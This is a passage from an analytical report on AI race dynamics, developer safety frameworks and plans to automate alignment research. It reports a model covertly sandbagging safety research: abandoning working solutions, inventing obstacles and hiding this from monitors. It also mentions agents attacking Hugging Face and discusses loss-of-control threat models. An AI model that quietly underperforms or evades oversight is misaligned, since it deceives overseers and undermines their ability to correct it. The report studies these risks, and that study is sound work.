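The two models differ on knowledge because they describe different situations. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model will all build the AI whatever happens, so they can use knowledge only to judge how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms may hold back for as long as others do. A company deciding whether to slow down is probably closer to the second case, and hidden AI models are a real obstacle for it. Curi and colleagues report that in September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. Its competitors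 had been comparing themselves with Astra, a weaker model.

### The Manhattan Trap

Governments might race for military reasons as well as for profit. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for a national race to superintelligence defeats itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them.

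The first is war. If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres would be too large to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, which would mean a race so close that neither side had time for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

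The second danger is losing control. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a major power would threaten its own country if it escaped control. A decisive advantage also requires a very fast jump in ability, since gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Methods of control are most likely to fail during such a jump.

The third risk is that a country racing to protect its democracy could lose it to a coup after winning the race. Whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country as over foreign enemies, which would make a coup much easier.

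Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other will, and races only because it fears that the other won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

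The conclusion follows from the two assumptions only if the dangers are also likely enough, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

### A two-player example

Suppose, for illustration, that winning a race alone is worth 100, losing it is worth 20, and lost control is worth 0 to both players. If both hold back, each gets 70. Any race ends in lost control with probability *q*, whether one player races or both. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so each expects 60(1 − *q*). The table gives one player's average result.

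| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player holds back** | 70 | 20(1 − *q*) |
| **Player races** | 100(1 − *q*) | 60(1 − *q*) |

If the rival races, racing is always better, because 60 is more than 20. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when 100(1 − *q*) is more than 70, that is, when *q* is below 0.3. Below that level, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers to race whatever the other does, so with *q* at 0.2 they end up with 48 each, although both could have had 70 by holding back.

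Above 0.3, neither player wants to be the only one racing, so mutual restraint holds if each trusts the other. But mutual racing is stable too, because a player who stops alone falls from 60(1 − *q*) to 20(1 − *q*). How much trust restraint needs depends on the risk:

| Risk of lost control, *q* | Chance that the rival holds back must exceed |
|---|---|
| 20% | No chance is high enough |
| 40% | 71% |
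| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 23% |

Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that much less than complete trust can be enough, but only when racing is very dangerous. If a race had a 10% chance of war, then a 15% chance of lost control, then a 10% chance of a coup, and all three were equally bad, the total risk would be about 31%, just enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Someone who thinks each danger is half as likely should still want to race.

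The example assumes that both players agree about *q*, but the estimates of LeCun and Amodei suggest that they may not. If one thinks the risk is 10% and the other thinks it is 50%, the first will race and the second, knowing this, will race too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the least cautious participant may decide the outcome for everyone. This risk grows with the number of participants. If five rivals each have a 90% chance of holding back, and decide independently, the chance that all five do is 59%.

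The example also treats the players as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a follower, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Two of its four "worlds" resemble the example. In "preemption", both countries race, and in "trust", each is willing to pause if the other does. In "safe harmony", catastrophe would be so bad that each pauses whatever the other does. In "subversion", the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the follower races because cutting corners is its only chance to overtake. A leader's pause may therefore fail to end the race even when pausing is its best choice.

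Roussel and colleagues expect restraint to become more attractive because people increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as very harmful. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Their evidence includes a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction, but public concern is only indirect evidence of what governments would give up.

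### Whether a worse catastrophe would stop a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives a strong reply to this kind of optimism. In Tan's model, the race has already begun, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both sides equally. A player who waits can still suffer the catastrophe when its rival launches, so the harm counts against both waiting and launching and cancels out when the two are compared.

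The two-player example has the same feature. If lost control is worth −900 instead of 0, both choices lose an extra 900*q* on average against a rival that races, and racing is still better by 40(1 − *q*). Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which players launch despite a negative expected value, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also predicts that smaller AI disasters will not deter the players, because the prize for winning remains.

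But the severity of the catastrophe matters a great deal if the rival is holding back. With catastrophe valued at −900, the risk above which a player prefers not to race alone falls from 30% to 3%. Fear of catastrophe can therefore preserve existing restraint, even if it can't end a race by itself. This fits a 2025 RAND model that Tan describes, in which players choose before the race begins and cooperation is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

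Tan's result also requires that dropping out does not reduce the risk, which is false if competition makes people careless. Suppose the risk of losing control is 20% with one racer and 40% with two. Dropping out is then better than racing whenever the payoff from lost control is below −100, even though the rival continues. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some reason to expect a higher risk with two racers than with one, but nobody has measured the difference.

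One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. If the winner had to give 20 of its 100 to the loser, the original threshold would fall from 30% to 12.5%, and a player would also lose less by letting its rival win. Reducing enmity has a similar effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### Deterrence without a finish line

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring rivals from racing to AGI by threatening to sabotage their projects. Hendrycks also led the work on the AGI score, and Schmidt used to run Google.

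They don't treat AGI as a target, arguing that AI abilities develop so unevenly that "there is no clear finish line" for achieving it. They would instead base policy on three abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. But they consider "superintelligence" a useful term, and their plan centers on preventing any one country from using superintelligence to dominate the others.

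Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to come from fully automated recursive self-improvement. Ten thousand copies of a system that did world-class research at 100 times human speed might speed up progress only tenfold, but that would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. They think people would probably lose control if they let this process run at full speed. They would like the accepted risk to be close to three in a million, the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

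Rivals have reason to fear such a project whether it succeeds or fails, because success could leave them at its owner's mercy and failure could kill them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect governments to disable one another's most threatening projects, and call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that deterred each superpower from attacking the other. A government could use increasingly forceful methods:

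1. Spy on the project.
2. Sabotage it secretly, for instance by corrupting its training data.
3. Openly attack its computers, cooling or power supply with software.
4. Bomb its data centres.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Data centres above ground have no reliable defence against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still reach them. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments could keep the standoff stable by explaining in advance how they would respond, placing data centres far from cities and letting rivals see enough to tell ordinary AI services from dangerous projects. The standoff is meant to be temporary and would end with several countries jointly supervising a slow, low-risk move to superintelligence and sharing the benefits.

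Sabotage could in principle make restraint stable in the two-player example. With *q* at 10%, a player who races alone expects 90, while restraint is worth 70, so restraint is unstable. If a sabotaged project left its owner with 50, racing alone would be worse than restraint once the chance of successful sabotage was above one half. The threat of sabotage could deter racing even between governments that did not fear losing control.

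The plan does not depend on identifying when AGI has been reached, but it does need a threshold for action, which has some of the same problems. A government would have to recognise that a rival's research was about to become fully automated. The last few percent of automation could speed up research the most, but might change little that a spy could see from outside a data centre. A government that waited for certainty could act too late, while one that acted on weak evidence might attack a company that was only serving its customers.

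Escalation is another danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone. Better software security, which is desirable for almost every other reason, could therefore make this plan more dangerous.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, particularly if the attacking country's leaders still regarded superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. The threat of attack is therefore least believable early on, when sabotage would be safest. The same doubt weakens the case for the first danger in the Manhattan Trap, since governments that don't believe in superintelligence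 have little reason to attack a project to build it.

Deterrence of this kind also depends on AI needing huge data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave too many targets to threaten.

### The case for racing

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and dedicated to "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). The argument is that if AGI is as powerful as its developers expect, the country that gets it first will set the terms for everyone else, and that only a government can provide enough money, chips and security.

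Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI, unlike the atomic bomb, would not be obvious once achieved. A programme to acquire it would first need to define it, and would then need a reason to stop once it met that definition. Hendrycks and colleagues add that satellites could detect such a project, that a large share of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals, and that China would not quietly wait for it to succeed.

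Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for racing but takes the problem of control seriously. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of its lead to work on alignment at the critical moment. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this, since a leader with a big enough advantage can take full safety precautions and still win. But the model assigns the lead at random, while a real country has to gain it by moving faster, and its rivals can respond by speeding up.

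It is also unclear how much a lead would improve safety. Suppose a country is a year ahead and uses six months of that lead to reduce a 20% risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in the earlier illustration, the risk falls only to about 19%. If the work halves the risk each year, it falls to about 14%. The leader would also have to be willing to slow down while a rival caught up. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do so, because it seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned.

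Curi and colleagues report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "nothing else matters". In the two-player example, his conclusion follows from his premise, because racing is the best reply to a rival that is certain to race, unless disaster is certain. Katzke and Futerman make the same point with an American government that sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If the government considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. But it should hold back if it can reduce the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10%. Bessent's statement treats China's choice as fixed, although American actions could affect it.

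Others argue that a country needs strong models for its defence. If an attacker can use AI to find flaws in the software that runs power stations, the defender needs a model at least as good to find them first. This is a good reason not to fall far behind in cybersecurity, and it applies even if superintelligence never arrives. The argument's main weakness is that finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that operators of critical infrastructure may leave known flaws open for years, because they can't interrupt service or because the company that wrote the software has closed. A six-month lead in models would do little to help those operators.

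The argument also falls short of justifying a race to AGI. A country can defend itself with models that find flaws, detect intrusions and help to develop vaccines, and it can judge each model by whether it works. Katzke and Futerman note that the dominant view in American politics in 2024 was that the country should keep a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require building superintelligence first.

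### Whether China is pursuing AGI

The argument from China depends on whether China is pursuing AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, states that China and the United States are racing to build AGI, and that China's national government shares this goal with the company DeepSeek and others. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces the goal to a 2017 government plan that mentions models and theory for "general artificial intelligence".

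Rendall and colleagues disagree. They see neither the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race nor, at least in public, a Chinese attempt to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* found in July 2025 that China had not officially made AGI a national goal, although the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, had explicitly discussed it in 2023.

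China's position then changed slightly. In March 2026, AGI appeared for the first time in a consequential national policy document, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). A LessWrong post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, translates the passage as a call to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" and notes that it takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

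A commenter on the same post disputes the translation, arguing that the Chinese phrase means something closer to "general-purpose AI", which would not have to match people at most cognitive tasks. If so, the 2017 plan is also weak evidence of a race to AGI. Another commenter replies that five-year plans matter more than earlier AI plans because they set top-level priorities and often affect officials' promotions. The five-year plan therefore shows some official interest, but a call to explore possible paths is much weaker than an order to build AGI first.

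China's main AI policies focus on putting AI to use. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* encourages adoption in nearly every industry between 2025 and 2035. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines, partly because of industry constraints. It names two important exceptions, the founder of DeepSeek and the head of Alibaba. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's head announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

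The public evidence therefore fits a country where some leading companies want AGI and the government mostly wants useful AI while keeping its options open. It can't rule out a secret programme, and a government that wanted to race but lacked advanced chips could look as though it had chosen not to. Still, the evidence does not support Bessent's certainty. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China might start racing because Americans insist that it already is. In the two-player example, with *q* at 50%, an American government that lowered its estimate of the chance that China would hold back from 60% to 40% would switch to racing, and China would then have good reason to do the same.

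American AI companies also have rivals at home, not only in China. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic rather than contribute to a race between it and OpenAI. Both companies are American, so the US government could slow them down together without either losing its place to the other.

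## Writing a developer's plan

Unless a government slows all the leading companies down together, each has to decide for itself when to add safeguards and when to stop. The arrival of AGI is no use as a signal for these decisions because experts disagree about whether it has happened. Microsoft and OpenAI have also dropped the clause that made their contract depend on the answer. Companies instead plan around capability thresholds. Each threshold is a specific, testable ability, such as automating AI research, and a company adds stated safeguards when its AI gains that ability.

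### What the company frameworks require

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company runs automated tests on its models and follows up with closer study by experts. It rates a model High if the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

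For self-improvement, a High model helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A Critical model either outperforms human research scientists or, for several months, lets OpenAI make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, and it committed to halting development until it had worked out what those should be. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

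*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. Early evidence of the model's hacking ability led OpenAI to tighten its internal security and, in early August, to slow the model's development. OpenAI released Astra about a month later. The Critical threshold affected what OpenAI did, but OpenAI itself wrote the standard, tested the model and decided to release it.

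Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain capability level, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards.

For example, in May 2025 Anthropic activated a set of safeguards called ASL-3, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. It includes programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that month, the company could deploy a model if the model was well short of the next threshold or if the stricter safeguards were ready. If neither was true, Anthropic had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until the safeguards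 were ready.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The table, based on Williams and Freund's comparison, shows what changed for automated AI research.

| | Old policy | Policy from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability that counts | Doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, with a higher threshold for dramatic acceleration | Fitting two years of AI progress into one |
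| What Anthropic must do | Make a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Pursue the relevant goals in its own published roadmap |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, with an exception if rivals go ahead | No commitment to pause |
| What it recommends to the whole industry | Nothing separate | A "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely |

Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had also moved slowly, and no single company could implement some of the safeguards planned for later.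 RAND, a research organisation, considers it currently impossible to protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had passed a higher threshold, because passing one could have meant very costly safeguards or a pause.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. In Anthropic's defence, its promise to pause was never unconditional. The first version of the policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, and the second widened it to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Williams and Freund note that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

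Their view went from rather negative to more positive. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not keep, and they value the new Risk Reports, which the company has to publish every three to six months. These reports explain why the company decided to go ahead, and cover unreleased models that add significant risk. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting.

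As in the earlier two-player example, Anthropic would probably lose by stopping alone. But mutual restraint depends on what each side expects of the other, and a public promise to pause is one of the few ways to create that expectation. Anthropic now says it will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. A rival could treat this as an offer, but it would have to trust Anthropic's judgement of when the condition was met. In April Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses. Any company has that freedom, so the statement gives rivals no commitment to rely on.

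### AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

The threshold for automated research has since had its first real use. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the two ways to meet it under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in how fast its models improve. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more.

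Doubling the pace of AI progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra's rough guess, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), is that AI would now have to make each researcher about ten times as fast. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If training computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments is fixed, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

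*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, investigating how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR studied scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

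Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
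| Other assumptions about how hard the tests are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times |

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may also exaggerate the change. If the usual pace were 10 points a year but the company had managed only 8 in the comparison period, a rise to 16 would look like a doubling but would be only 1.6 times the usual pace.

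METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This is close to Cotra's figure, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence, and Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

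Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, although METR's conclusion that it saw none is public. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories speed up.

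### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic's statements changed quickly. In its August risk report, it publicly put AI's speed-up of progress at less than a factor of two. METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not. METR (2026) had criticised the previous risk report in May, partly because it relied on a small staff survey that was hard to interpret.

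The next statements came in the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and on 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 9 November it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, basing this judgement on its forecasts for future models and the general speed of its progress, not on the performance of current models. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading.

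Letting expectations count makes sense, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's review of public models, warns that measurement is also becoming harder. But outsiders cannot check a forecast that the company keeps private. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

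Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to slow down. It plans to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more security research, systematic alignment assessments and tougher testing of its safeguards. The "strong argument" about catastrophe is only a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Unlike OpenAI's announcement of the "AGI era", the threshold came with stated duties, but it left open whether research should continue at the same speed.

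Anthropic also has a business reason to want this acceleration. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the company's core plan, and says Anthropic claims that it will lose to rivals without self-improvement. On this reading, doubling the pace of research would advance the business plan, even though the safety policy treats it as a warning.

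Ideally, the people who judge what to do about it should not depend on that success. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. But on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

A framework also needs people to apply it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to the summary of that report in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The change, which OpenAI called streamlining, came weeks after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

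OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. It said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement who all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) adds that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team, and includes an apology for its earlier version. TNW's update says the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

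The two accounts largely agree that different people now handle different risks, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Putting risk experts closer to the engineers could help them notice problems, but may also leave nobody responsible for the risks as a whole. OpenAI slowed Astra's development after the reported change, which is some evidence that its process still worked.

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, gave it four years to work out how to align superintelligence, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team the following year, and Fortune reported that it had never received the promised computing power. Outsiders could do little about it because OpenAI was free to break its promise.

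### From AGI to an automated AI researcher

The Superalignment team wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research. OpenAI has since made a broader version of this idea its most urgent goal. Pachocki lists the company's three priorities:

- Build an automated AI researcher, use it to work on alignment, and find ways for people to remain part of the process by which AI improves itself.
- Deliver the scientific progress and economic growth that very intelligent machines make possible.
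- Give everyone a "personal AGI".

The term AGI now appears only in the third priority, as something like a product. OpenAI's target date for the automated researcher is March 2028. As a milestone, it aimed to have an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, by September 2026. Kahn reports that the company says it achieved this by its own metrics. The full researcher would choose its own questions and run experiments with less human input.

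This is a better-defined target than AGI. It concerns one kind of work, and OpenAI can observe that work every day. The company has published some useful figures:

- In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour.
- More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.
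- High-level research planning made up only a minimal share of the work that people gave to agents.

The 3.1 figure measures effort, and an agent's day on a narrow task may be worth much less than a scientist's day spent deciding what to try next. The intervention rate is more informative because it shows where people are still necessary. But "less human input" is a matter of degree, and OpenAI will again decide for itself whether it has reached the goal.

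The new target probably raises the control problem sooner, because an automated researcher can lack many human abilities and still help build a stronger successor. It also works inside the company, often on the code that trains and monitors other models, so a hidden fault in its work could spread to them. One advantage is that OpenAI can run such a system without releasing it, record what it does and limit its access. But OpenAI admits it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

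Pachocki pursues this anyway, partly for competitive reasons. He thinks focusing on self-improvement is the only way to stay at the frontier, although he does not think greatly accelerating the research is right for the field as a whole. He also expects to need powerful, aligned AI to defend against other people's AI, and points out that past safety methods often grew out of general progress. For example, nobody could monitor a model's chain of thought until reasoning models existed. Kahn objects that this reasoning is circular, since the proposed answer to dangerous AI is more powerful AI.

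### Using AI to solve alignment

Good's 1965 proviso was that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it, and relying on this is now close to a company strategy. The strategy works only if AI systems can do useful alignment research, people can tell good results from bad ones, and the systems actually try. Three recent studies each test one of these conditions.

The best results are for well-defined problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers, trying to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. That is strong evidence that AI can already help with part of the work. But the agents could score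 each attempt and try again because every failure had a measure. The most worrying failures in a more capable system may be ones that nobody has learned to measure.

Choosing what to work on is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so that model may have been little better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

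A low score could mean that a model has poor judgement or that its values differ from the experts'. The experts' labels are also uncertain, since people match them only about three-quarters of the time. Still, newer models did not score higher, so progress in other areas has apparently not carried over to this kind of judgement.

One system has already failed the condition that systems actually try. OpenAI (2026), in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks and changed only how it described their purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when told the work was capabilities research and about 10% when told it was safety research. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed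 essentially no gap.

The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks Astra would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly. The secrecy is the main problem, because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

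If a company divided such agents equally between safety and capabilities, and the same gap applied to all their work, safety research would get only about five-eighths as much done as capabilities research. The company might not notice, because weak results could also mean that the problem is hard. The ratio comes from one model on particular tasks, so it is not a general estimate. But a company that plans to rely on AI for alignment research has to check every new model for this behaviour.

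### When to hand over

Even honest and capable AI systems doing research would eventually produce more work than people could check. Handover means letting AI systems take over decisions that people can no longer check or reverse. Researchers disagree about whether developers should plan for handover or try to prevent it.

One argument for a planned handover is that AI systems may at some point understand alignment better than any person. Requiring human approval would then slow the research and might make it worse, while less careful rivals went ahead. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is fairly hopeful about reaching that point. He argues that people can check experimental work more easily than conceptual work, and that good automated experiments could help them with the conceptual questions.

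John Wentworth is more pessimistic in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He thinks early AI systems that do research could fail without trying to deceive anyone, by producing solutions that look good to people but are wrong. A developer that relied on such a solution to build a much stronger system might not get another chance. The TASTE results give some support to Wentworth's worry, while Chen and colleagues' results support Carlsmith's hope for experimental work.

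Pachocki wants people to stay part of the process, but this is hard to ensure because a handover can happen without anyone deciding on it. Suppose a company's staff can properly check 1,000 research results a year, and its agents produce 1,000 this year and twice as many each year after that. In three years the staff could check only one result in eight, and in five years one in 32. Checking a random sample would still reveal common faults, but with one result in eight checked, a disastrous fault in a single result would have a seven-in-eight chance of being missed. According to Zinner, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may lose visibility of some processes as AI takes over more of its work.

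A company can prevent this kind of gradual handover by limiting how much unchecked work it builds on. This would slow its research, so the company should make the choice in its plan rather than leave it to project managers with deadlines.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for AI models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task if they can complete it only by working around the rules. THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared advanced models to powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised, and said an authorised person should always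 be able to stop one mid-task.

The ranking specifies what a model should do when its instructions conflict with human control, which plans often leave vague. For example, an agent that could finish an experiment only by switching off a monitor should leave the experiment unfinished. But that rule alone would not have prevented Astra's behaviour, since a model that quietly does poor work also fails its task without breaking into anything. The model must also report that it failed.

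Putting control first seems the better default because developers cannot yet show that a model's judgement is trustworthy enough to override people's. Supporters of handover could object that a strict ranking would make models defer to people even when the people are wrong, and this drawback will grow if models' judgement improves. A strict ranking also makes the choice of "authorised person" very important, because a model that accepts every order from its operator could help that operator seize power. A written code only describes the behaviour that a company wants, so Microsoft still has to train its models to follow it and test whether they do.

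### What a usable plan would state

A developer that wants an automated AI researcher could divide the work into steps and write down in advance what each step requires. The table illustrates such a plan and is not any company's policy.

| Ability sought | Evidence needed first | Who can stop the work |
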